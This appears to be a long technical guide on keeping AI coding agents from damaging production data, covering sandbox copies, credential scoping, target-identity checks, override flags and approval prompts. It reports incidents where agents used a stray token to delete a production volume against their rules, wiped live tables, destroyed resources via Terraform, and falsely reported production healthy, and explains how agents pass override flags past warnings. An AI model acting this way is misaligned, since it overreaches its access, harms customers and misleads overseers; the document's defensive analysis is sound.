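Salesforce relies more on platform settings than on changing the copied data. *Deploy Enhancements from Sandboxes* (2016) describes a default setting, "System email only", that blocks all email except automatic messages such as password resets. Salesforce also gives each sandbox a new identifier and substitutes it wherever the old one appeared, so the copy does not keep the original's identity. To keep messages from reaching staff, the copying process changes an address such as `anna@rental.example` to `anna=rental.example@example.com`. It does not change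 customers' addresses in contact records, so only the email setting protects customers, and an administrator can usually change that setting.

The altered address still contains the original, so the change prevents delivery without hiding the address. In a Salesforce forum, Blanco posted a script meant to restore the real addresses after each refresh, because the team needed working email in its sandboxes. An agent told to find out why a test message never arrived could write the same script. Oracle's customer-service software adds `.invalid` to every address, for staff and customers alike, according to Oracle's *All email addresses are invalidated on an upgrade or test site*. That covers more people but is just as easy to reverse.

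Customers can fill the gaps in Salesforce with their own script, which runs at the end of each copy. Salesforce's *SandboxPostCopy Interface* suggests using the script to clean records, but the script runs under a special account that cannot reach every type of data. If it fails, an administrator has to run it again after the sandbox is active. A team that masks data this way should keep everyone else out of the sandbox until somebody confirms that the script finished. The script should also cover connections to other systems, since the vendor checklist *Sandbox Refresh* notes that several connection settings still hold production values after a refresh.

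Microsoft's Power Platform doesn't clean a full copy, but it puts the new environment into administration mode, so only administrators can sign in, and stops background operations such as workflows and email synchronisation. The administrator then goes through a long list of connections and decides whether to disable, redirect or keep each one. Power Platform also doesn't offer production environments as targets for a copy, which would have prevented a mistake like the University of Cambridge's, where staff restored a backup over the live system.

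Pausing background operations leaves queued work in place. Microsoft warns that posts for Yammer, its workplace social network, may be queued in the copy without appearing in the list of system jobs. When the administrator turns background operations back on, the copy will post any such items a second time unless someone has redirected the connection. The pause also does not stop plug-ins and custom workflow code, which Microsoft notes on another page continue to run in administration mode. An agent with an administrator's login can still sign in, and its first edit could trigger one of those plug-ins.

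### When the cleaned copy is the only one left

A neutralised copy is a poor backup, as GitLab discovered on 31 January 2017. An engineer meant to delete the data directory of a standby database but deleted the live database's directory instead. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the regular backups had been failing unnoticed because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The best remaining source was a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier to fill staging for a load test.

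GitLab's copying procedure removed all webhooks from staging so that no one would trigger them by accident. This was sensible, but restoring production from staging would then leave it without any customer's webhooks. In its first report, the next day, GitLab (2017) warned that the webhooks would be lost unless a regular backup still had them.

The original snapshot was still intact. GitLab loaded it a second time into a separate database, skipped the step that removes webhooks, and copied the missing table from there into production. GitLab restored the database without webhooks at 17:00 and the webhooks at around 18:00. Removing the webhooks had therefore added about an hour to a long outage. Most of the delay came from staging's slow disks, which made copying the data back to production take around 18 hours.

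Leaving the webhooks active in staging would have saved that hour, but it would have risked sending false notifications to customers' systems every day. A masked copy would have been a much worse backup, because nobody could have recovered the real names and addresses from it. A team that cleans its copies properly therefore needs a separate, unaltered backup that has the same protection as production and that nothing running in staging can reach.

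## Keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of what followed is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

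The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. PocketOS rented its volumes from the hosting company Railway, so the agent needed a Railway token to delete one. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too.

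When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As in the Replit case, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. But nothing in the request would have shown that such a guess was wrong, because the request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses visitors use to reach a service. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind, which works on everything its owner can access. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the token had such broad access, and that Railway did not warn them when they created it.

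### How long the outage lasted

Published accounts disagree about the date of the incident. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which matches the 24 April date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April, when the news was spreading. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) mistakenly calls Sunday the day after the incident.

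The OECD entry also gives the outage as 30 hours. That figure seems to come from Crane's post, but Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers could work again, but without any bookings from the past three months. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

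The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes from when he and Crane got in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated 27 April, which would fit Sunday evening in the United States, and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

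Railway keeps extra backups at another site in case of disaster. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The first reports of permanent loss were corrected, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), in a passage evidently about this case, still describes the backups as unrecoverable.

Railway's control panel already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended that delay to its API and to backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

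### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The case against the agent is that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent's access to a credential does not excuse the deletion. Cursor had also advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying a production environment. According to Tom's Hardware, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

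Others blame PocketOS. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer replied that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. PocketOS created the token, stored it where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Cooper likewise described a customer's "rogue" AI that held a token with full permissions.

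The best argument against Railway is that customers cannot guard against permissions they do not know a token has. The company had also recognised that people delete volumes by mistake, since its control panel gave them two days to undo a deletion. Its API did not give them that time. Abdelwahab defends the API by saying that deployment scripts rely on it to carry out any authenticated request, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

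*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the case as an insurer might, treats it as a layered failure in which the agent could reach a token with broad permissions and Railway's design let a single request reach both production and its backups. That is the fairest reading. A change by Railway would protect the most people, including careless customers, but a team setting up a test environment today controls only its own part, which at PocketOS was the token in the file.

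### The most powerful credential within reach

PocketOS's staging environment did not protect production because the agent's session could read a token that worked on both. A program in a test environment can do whatever the credentials it can read allow, including in production. Even if the rental firm gave staging its own server and a login that the live server rejects, an agent with the firm's hosting token could still delete both servers. Separate cloud accounts also fail to protect production if a key to the live account is stored in the test account.

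*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as what it can cause once its tools, credentials, network access and enforced limits are combined. The paper describes a team of three developers whose agents ran commands without asking for approval, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so no data was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command from deleting a table of customers.

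The three authors work for a security company, and their example is anonymous, so it cannot show how common such set-ups are. Evidence on the remedies is also limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found incident reports and single organisations' accounts of isolating their agents, but no controlled comparison. The case for the measures below therefore rests mainly on the fact that an agent cannot use a key it cannot obtain.

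### List what the agent can read

An agent that runs on a programmer's laptop normally runs under that programmer's user account, so it can open almost any file that the programmer can. The first step is therefore to list every credential within its reach. At the rental firm, the list might look like this:

| Where to look | What might be there | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | `.env.old`, with the live connection string | Change the password, then delete the file |
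| Environment variables | A live payment key that a startup file sets in every session | Start the agent with only the variables it needs |
| The programmer's home folder | A saved login for the hosting company | Run the agent under another user account or on another machine |
| Browser | An open session in the live booking system | Give the agent an empty browser profile |
| Repository history | A storage key that somebody removed from the code in 2024 | Revoke the key, because old versions still contain it |

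Saved browser sessions are easy to overlook as credentials because they don't look like passwords. Wang and colleagues recreated a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

A person should run the search for credentials with an ordinary script, from the same user account and folder as the agent. If the agent runs the script, every key the script prints may go to the company that hosts the model.

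For each credential, the list should record which systems it gives access to, what it can do there and when it expires. This information has to come from the provider's settings or documentation, because a token's limits can't be inferred from its name or purpose. A search at PocketOS would have found the token, but the staff thought of it as a token for domains and might have left it in place. They would have discovered the danger only by checking what else it could do.

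The provider's list of active tokens is a useful second source because it includes tokens that nobody can find in a file. But until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announces that administrators can now review all workspace tokens. PocketOS's token was an account token, so this list might not have included it.

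Replacing a key does not always disable the old one. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns that creating a new connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database service, leaves the old string working. After revoking a key, the rental firm should try using it, and cross it off the list only when the provider rejects it.

The first search might take an afternoon. The lasting cost is repeating it, because programmers create new tokens whenever a task needs one.

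### Give the agent its own logins

Each environment should have its own login, and the agent should hold only the one for staging. Separate logins alone would probably not have protected PocketOS. They make credential errors more likely, because a password for one system fails on the other, and a credential error led the PocketOS agent to look for another way in.

It helps more to run the agent under its own user account, or on its own machine, with only the files and logins for the task. Whether this would have hidden PocketOS's token depends on where the file was. Abdelwahab describes a token stored on the user's machine, while *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* describes the agent searching the codebase. A separate machine would have hidden the file if it was on the laptop but outside the project folder, but not if it was in the project, because the agent would have received a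 copy along with the code.

Hosting companies now sell ready-made isolated machines for agents. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) describes virtual machines with several coding agents already installed. A user can connect one to an environment's private network so that the agent can work with existing databases. If that environment is production, the agent can reach production databases even though its machine is isolated.

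Running an agent on a clean machine is inconvenient. On a programmer's laptop, the agent can use every tool the programmer has already signed in to, but on a clean machine it stops at the first missing login. Someone then has to decide whether to supply that login, and if they are in a hurry, they may copy over the whole settings file.

### Limit each token by environment and by action

Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane was not quite right to complain that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. But a project token can delete a volume within its environment, according to *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a bug report by the customer 0xsikipon.

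| Railway token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project, for production | One environment | Yes |
| Project, for staging | One environment | No |

A staging token would have been safe, but it would not have worked if the domains belonged to the live service, as custom domains usually do. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but that is doubtful for this task. In seanbnu's forum thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, another customer says that project tokens cannot attach custom domains. If that is correct, PocketOS needed a workspace or account token, and either could have deleted the database.

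PocketOS lacked a token limited to specific actions, such as changing domains. Railway's ordinary tokens still have no such limit. When dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* in August 2026, the accepted answer was that Railway has none, with a suggestion to instruct the agent to ask before making destructive changes. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume despite already having a rule against destructive commands.

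Other companies offer finer limits. Qovery (2026), another hosting platform, introduced tokens that let their owner permit each action separately, because a role that can modify an environment can often also delete it. *Sep 3, 2026* (2026), a release note from the cloud database company Snowflake, describes a limit that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent gets only the permissions that both the user's role and the limit allow, so the user can keep full access for manual work.

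An expiry time is a cruder limit, but it works even on tokens people have forgotten. The token at PocketOS was long-lived. If it had expired an hour after someone last changed a domain, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Narrow tokens also fail more often, and each failure tempts people to use a broader one. The customer who found that project tokens could delete volumes was complaining that those tokens could not rename volumes. The only workaround was to use a workspace or account token, so a team that wanted to rename one disk had to give its deployment script far more power.

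### Block the network route

A network rule can stop an agent even when it has found a working key. In the example from Salomon and colleagues, a rule that blocked the developers' machines from the production database would have stopped both deletions, but also the legitimate debugging the agents were there to do.

The same rule would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its request to Railway's public API rather than connecting to the production database. The API serves staging and production at the same address, so blocking that address to protect production would also have stopped the agent from managing staging through the API.

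For this reason, a list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of prohibited ones. The rental firm's agent needs to reach the staging database, the model provider and perhaps a server from which it downloads software libraries. Everything else can stay blocked, including the hosting company's API. The drawback is a small but steady number of failed downloads and requests to allow another address.

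Network rules also limit the damage when a system accepts a credential it should have refused. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October 2026. The attacker stole a credential meant only for building customers' programs. An internal scheduling system also accepted it, which let the attacker read data from other builds, including some of their secrets. Railway replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could reach. Unlike the deletion at PocketOS, this was a deliberate attack, but both began with a credential that could do more than its owners thought.

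### Let another service hold the key

Some tasks need access to production. If the rental firm's live renewals start failing, the agent may have to see the error messages, and copying them by hand every few minutes soon becomes tedious. In that case, a small intermediary service can hold the live key and make requests on the agent's behalf.

Suppose the firm's service offers two operations, "count failed renewals by error" and "show the error for one renewal". The agent requests one of them with a login that works only on this service. The service checks the request, adds the live key, forwards it to the live system and returns the result without the key. If the agent asks to delete a booking, the request fails because the service has no such operation, and the agent can't bypass the service without the live key.

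An intermediary would have suited PocketOS best, because its provider offered no token limited to domains. The intermediary would have kept the same powerful token on a server that the agent could not read. It would have accepted only the operations "add domain" and "remove domain", so it would have rejected a `volumeDelete` request.

The protection comes from the short list of operations. An intermediary that adds the key to any request it receives keeps the key secret but still lets the agent delete the database. Railway's own intermediary for agents, its MCP server, is somewhere between these two designs. According to Abdelwahab, users sign in through a browser, choose which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and keep no token on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that offering only predefined tools means an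 agent cannot "go rogue". Permission by project may not separate staging from production if both belong to the same project.

Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production databases by default, broader access only when a task needs it, and separate approval before any change to the tables' structure. Requests for approval have to be rare, or programmers will stop reading them, as with the Rails warning.

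Somebody also has to write, run and extend the intermediary. If a task requires a customer's payment history and the intermediary can't yet retrieve it, the agent must wait until a programmer adds that operation. A firm with one programmer may do better to keep the agent out of production altogether and put up with copying error messages by hand.

A service that holds many keys is also an attractive target. In the October attack, the intruder obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, about 100,000 of them. Cooper and colleagues believe the intruder wanted keys for AI services to resell. The rental firm's intermediary should therefore hold only the keys its few operations use and run on a server that nothing in staging, including the agent, can log in to.

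## Making tools check which system they are about to change

Keeping production credentials away from an agent does not help when somebody has deliberately given it access. In July 2026, a developer redesigning parts of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, directly to the live database. The agent could also explore the code repository, run commands and repair the database by itself, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). Within ten minutes it had wiped all 22 tables. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July.

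The agent had been using Prisma, a tool that many web programs use to read and change their databases. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and lists the differences. The command's `--shadow-database-url` option takes the address of a second database that Prisma can use as scratch space, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

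The site lost its users and reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools, and 21 comparison set-ups. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an out-of-date folder in the project. That folder had no record of the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared altogether. A few minutes later the agent stopped, checked and told the developer what it had done. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These details come from the developer's post on Reddit, but Prisma's documentation describes the same behaviour.

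### Why Prisma wipes a shadow database

A migration is a file of commands that change a database's structure, for example by adding a column. Suppose the rental firm has three migrations. The first creates the `customers` table, the second adds a telephone column to it, and the third creates the `bookings` table. No single file describes the finished structure, so Prisma works it out by running all three in order on an empty database and inspecting the result.

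Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes a second, temporary database in which Prisma replays the project's migrations. Comparing the result with the programmer's development database shows whether somebody has changed the development database by hand. The replay has to start from an empty database, because a first migration that creates a `customers` table would fail if the table already existed. Prisma therefore empties the shadow database at the start of each run without requesting confirmation, since a scratch database should hold nothing of value.

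Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards, so users do not have to enter an address. But some hosting companies do not let customers create databases by command, so those customers have to set up a shadow database by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma treats whatever is at that address as disposable. The documentation warns that entering the main database's address instead "might delete all the data in your database".

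Several customers of Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, have made the same mistake:

- bushmasterhtps (2026), in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, lost about nine months of work records. The command had used `$DATABASE_URL`, the variable that normally holds a program's main connection string, as the shadow address.
- yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, found no tables left. The only backup dated from after the deletion and was empty.
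- azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, lost the database of a live business.
- yousefnijim (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, still had all 37 tables with the correct structure, but without a single row in them. Anyone who only listed the tables would have seen nothing wrong.

None of the four posts mentions an agent, so people evidently make this mistake too. Four posts on one company's forum are not enough to show how often it happens.

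The same command wiped the database at Wisp, where an agent had picked up production credentials from a stray settings file. According to Wisp, the agent passed the live database's address twice, once as the database to examine and once as the shadow database. It treated the command as read-only and then reported that production was "completely healthy". Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out that the word "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing.

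The variable in that command was called `PROD`, so the agent had apparently identified the system correctly. It misjudged what the command would do there, so a reminder to check the target would probably not have stopped it. A check inside Prisma, just before the step that empties the database, could have stopped the command.

### Errors that supply the override

Many tools warn before they destroy data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains why these warnings fail with agents. When a destructive command ran with nobody at the keyboard, older versions of Prisma stopped and printed an error. These errors included "Use --force to run this command without user interaction" and a recommendation to use `--accept-data-loss`. A script that rebuilds a test database every night needs such options, but the error presents them as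 the next step to an agent that is trying to get past it.

Madden cites a user's report that a request to change one field in a database's structure ended with 87 tables dropped. The project's settings file, `.env`, pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check which database it was about to change. Older versions of Prisma offered to reset the entire database whenever it did not match the migrations, and users could accept by typing a single `y`.

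Like the Rails override, `--accept-data-loss` is the same on every system, so an agent that routinely uses it on staging can use it on production too. If the override had to name its target, as in `--accept-data-loss-on=staging`, and the tool checked that name against the database it had opened, the staging command would fail on production.

Prisma also tries to detect whether a person is present. Its `migrate dev` command does not run in a non-interactive environment, such as an ordinary Docker container. But Prisma's documentation includes instructions for starting the container in interactive mode, which lets the command run, and an agent can follow them as easily as a programmer can.

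In the code for Ruby on Rails' *Active Record DatabaseTasks*, setting the override variable `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK` to any value skips the check. Somebody who sets it to `0` to restore the check therefore disables it.

A second Rails message can lead an agent to mislabel the live database. When the environment name stored in a database differs from the program's environment, Rails suggests replacing the stored name, as makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* shows. Suppose the rental firm's live database stores the name `live`, which is not on the protected list by default. An agent with the wrong connection string gets this message and may follow the suggestion, relabelling the database as `development`.

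Better wording would help somewhat, as it did when Wang and colleagues added full warnings to their replications, but it would not prevent the deletion if the agent went ahead anyway.

### A clean-up that used the wrong record

The DataTalks.Club deletion had a different cause. Terraform, the tool involved, uses a state file to list the cloud resources it manages. Running `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. On the evening of 26 February 2026, the list changed twice.

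| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Alexey Grigorev starts work on a new computer | Nothing, because the file is still on the old one | Nothing |
| Terraform has begun to create duplicates | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The agent unpacks an archive from the old computer | The live course platform | The live course platform |

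Grigorev let the agent run Terraform and noticed that it was creating many resources that should already have existed. Grigorev cancelled the run and told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one.

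The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one. It said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been sensible before the files changed places, but now the command deleted the database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and the servers.

The new website and the course platform shared a cloud account, so checking the account would not have prevented this. The tool would have had to compare the resources it was about to delete with those the task concerned. A rule that a clean-up may delete only resources created after the task began would have allowed it to remove the duplicates, which were about an hour old, but would have stopped the command when it reached the older database.

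Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so Terraform uses the same record from every computer. This removes the condition that produced the duplicates, but it does not protect against an agent pointed at the wrong project's record.

### Reading an identity from the target

Prisma treated a database as disposable because of the field its address was in, and Terraform relied on a file on a laptop. Neither took the information from the system it was about to change. A safer tool reads an identity from the target and compares it with the one the task expects. At the rental firm, a command for deleting test bookings could begin like this:

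```
delete_test_bookings(connection, expected):
    actual = read_identity(connection)

    if actual is missing:
        stop("This database has no identity")
    if actual is different from expected:
        stop("Expected " + expected + ", found " + actual)

    run the deletion on the same connection
```

The person or script that starts the agent should supply the expected identity. If the identity is stored in the same `.env` file as the connection string, somebody who copies production's file into staging changes both at once, so the check will pass even though staging now points to production.

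The deletion has to use the same connection as the check. Otherwise the program may check one database and delete from another, for instance because a second setting has a different default. The check also has to run immediately before the deletion, because an agent that checked the target at the start of a two-hour session may have changed a setting since then.

If the system's identity doesn't match the expected one, the error message should include both identities and should not offer an option to skip the check. The agent should then stop and report the mismatch.

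The identity can be a row in a small table, which takes minutes to add, but a copy of the database includes that row. PostgreSQL gives each server installation a number when it is created, and that number is harder to copy by accident. If the firm exports the live data and loads it into staging, staging keeps its own number. Copying the whole disk does copy the number, however. All databases on one server also share the number, so the check should compare the database's name too.

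Tools that manage whole cloud accounts can identify a system by its account number. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, provides a setting called `allowed_account_ids`, which lists the accounts Terraform may touch, and describes it as protection against destroying a live environment. In the forum question *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, CodegeassBala describes a set-up in which a group of resources with no account of its own went to whichever account the user was logged in to. The reply recommended `allowed_account_ids`.

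### Refusing production or permitting only staging

HashiCorp also offers the opposite setting, `forbidden_account_ids`, which lists the accounts that Terraform must not touch. Similarly, a tool that checks a database marker can either refuse to run when the marker is `production` or run only when the marker matches one particular test system.

Suppose the rental firm's staging database has the identity `staging-7f3a`, stored in a table, and an agent runs the deletion command.

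| Database that the command has opened | Refuse if `production` | Run only if `staging-7f3a` |
|---|---|---|
| Staging, with its own marker | Runs | Runs |
| Live, with the right marker | Refuses | Refuses |
| Live, with no marker or with `prod` | Deletes live data | Refuses |
| A colleague's staging database | Deletes the colleague's tests | Refuses |
| Staging, just refilled from the live database | Refuses | Refuses |
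| The same copy, with the marker removed but the cleaning unfinished | Runs | Refuses |
| Live, just filled from staging | Deletes live data | Deletes live data |

Both rules block changes to a fresh copy of the live system because it still carries the `production` marker. If the preparation script removes the marker and then fails, the first rule lets the agent work on a copy that may still contain real addresses and live webhooks. The second rule blocks changes until the script has finished cleaning the copy and written `staging-7f3a` into it.

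Neither rule helps in the last row, because the live database has the same identity as staging. A tool could still tell the two apart by the server's own number, provided the firm copied the data and not the whole disk.

Even when tools identify systems by server number, permitting known test systems is safer than blocking known live ones. Suppose the live server fails and the firm restores its data to a new server with a new number. If nobody adds that number to the forbidden list, a staging tool with the wrong connection string can delete the live bookings. A tool that permits only staging's number would block the deletion without needing an update.

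The stricter rule will regularly block harmless changes. A team that creates a new database for each test run would have to register each one, and a programmer who gets tired of this will switch the check off. The script that creates the database should therefore also write a marker identifying it and pass that identity to the agent. The agent's login should be able to read the marker but not change it, since an agent that can edit the marker can make the check pass.

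### How Prisma changed its tool

Prisma first tried to recognise the agent. Burk (2025), in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, announced that `prisma migrate reset` would require explicit confirmation if it detected a popular agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Replit. This check depends only on who runs the command, regardless of which database it would reset. A programmer with the wrong connection string gets no extra protection, and presumably neither does an agent that Prisma doesn't recognise.

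Burk's announcement also mentions only `migrate reset`. Eleven months later, Claude Opus 5 wiped the 22 tables with `migrate diff`, a command few people would have listed as dangerous.

Version 8 of Prisma removes some of the dangerous commands instead of guarding them. According to Madden, it has no reset command and no shadow database. Prisma works out a migration by comparing two stored descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. This is the most convincing part of the redesign, because it removes a field where an agent could mistakenly put a live database's address.

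Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure. Every migration specifies a starting version and a resulting version, and runs only on a database at the starting version. This check stops a migration run with the wrong connection string, as Madden writes, but only when the two databases are at different versions. Suppose the rental firm's staging and live databases are both at version 12, as they would be after every completed release. The agent writes a migration from version 12 to 13 that deletes a column of old notes, and runs it with the live connection string by mistake. The starting version matches, so the migration runs and deletes the notes from production.

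The marker stops a migration from running on a database structure it was not written for. This check is common and useful, but it does not identify the environment, because a copied database has the same marker as the original. A team that uses Prisma 8 still needs a separate check to identify the environment.

Version 8 has a `db update` command for quick changes during development. If a change would destroy data and nobody is at the keyboard, the command stops and lists each loss. The `-y` option allows only the losses on that list, whereas `--accept-data-loss` allowed any loss. An agent can still rerun the command with `-y`, but by then it has received the names of the columns and tables it is about to delete, and so has anyone who reads its log.

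Prisma 8 can also reject a `DELETE` command that has no condition, such as the one that would remove all 50,600 of the rental firm's bookings. This check covers only commands that go through Prisma, and Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from opening its own connection. For databases it hosts itself, Prisma plans to address this with an intermediary service that runs migrations for the agent.

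All of this is a company's description of its own product, and Madden gives no figures on deletions before and after the change. Adoption will take time. According to Madden, a normal installation now provides version 8, but that version lacks some features of version 7. Prisma's documentation still calls it a release candidate. Projects that stay on version 7 keep the shadow database.

### What a person's approval adds

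Many teams rely on a person to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study of how well this works. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise with an agent. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

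Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. People seem to learn from each harmless prompt to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

The testers did not work on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a low refusal rate to these factors alone.

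Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. Their settings are more informative, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically.

The content of prompts matters as well as their number. Anyone asked to approve the command that destroyed bushmasterhtps's records would have seen the word `diff` and a variable called `$DATABASE_URL`. To recognise the danger, they would have had to know which database the variable pointed to and what Prisma does with a shadow database. A useful prompt, such as "This will empty 37 tables in the production database", gives both facts. The tool can supply them if it has read the target's identity.

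People do read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so this does not prove that they would notice if the agent was about to change the wrong system. But a plan comes once per task and explains what the agent intends to do, so users have a reason to read it.

Grigorev faced both kinds of approval that evening. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the deletion. When Terraform listed the resources it was creating, Grigorev saw within moments that something was wrong and stopped it. An hour later the agent proposed `terraform destroy` with a plausible reason, and Grigorev let it go ahead. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's request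 for confirmation. A list of what it was about to delete would have included the course platform's database.

Since then, the agent has only prepared plans for Grigorev, who reads them and runs the commands. This is slow, but probably worth the time for a live system where such changes are rare. It also keeps the agent from answering confirmation prompts itself. Better prompts don't prevent that, because an agent that runs commands in a terminal can usually type `y`, or the name of the database, as well as a person can. If a team wants a person's consent, it has to request it somewhere the agent cannot respond, such as the hosting company's control panel under a login that only the person holds.

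## Limiting and undoing a mistaken change

Sometimes the earlier safeguards all fail. The agent has a login that works on production, no tool checks the target, and the command runs. The damage then depends on how much the command can destroy and how much of the loss the team can restore.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tried to measure whether the damage depends on the model, the rules in front of the database or the database system itself. They develop a database tool called LibreDB Studio. They preregistered their hypotheses and thresholds, filing them before collecting any data so that they could not fit them to the results.

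### Scripted mistakes and live agents

The researchers set up an invented shop with a production area and a staging area in each database system. Every fiftieth production record was a canary, planted so that its change or loss would reveal damage. After each run, a program compared the data with its earlier state, without using the agent's report. A canary counted as permanently lost if the database's own recovery features could not restore it.

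The first half of the study used no model. A script made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or running a staging clean-up on production, in four systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. It repeated them, with and without a prepared backup, under five permission set-ups:

- the default login, which in most systems may do anything
- a least-privilege login based on the vendor's documentation, which could change and delete rows but not drop or empty whole tables
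- the default login behind a simple blocklist, which rejects commands that match forbidden patterns
- the default login behind a stricter blocklist
- the least-privilege login and the stricter blocklist together

In the second half, an agent worked on tasks in nine systems over 9,468 trials. Some tasks were routine, such as marking an order as shipped. Others contained a hazard the instructions did not mention. In one, the user complained that staging was full of junk from old tests and asked for a clean-up. The agent had either the default or the least-privilege login, and no prepared backups.

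The simple agent had three tools and at most 15 turns, and it ran on six small open models on one laptop. Commercial agents are far more capable, so the rates of damage are weak evidence about them. Repeating the trials also added little information, because each of the four main models did every task three times per wording, and at least 94% of those sets ended with the same result all three times. The ways a database lost or kept its data are more likely to apply to commercial agents, because they do not depend on which model sent the command.

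### A clean-up that every rule allowed

The table covers the scripted mistakes that permanently destroyed canary records under the default set-up. Each case is one mistake on one system. SQLite is missing because it has no user accounts.

| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege stopped | Stricter blocklist stopped | Both together stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables and similar objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
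| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
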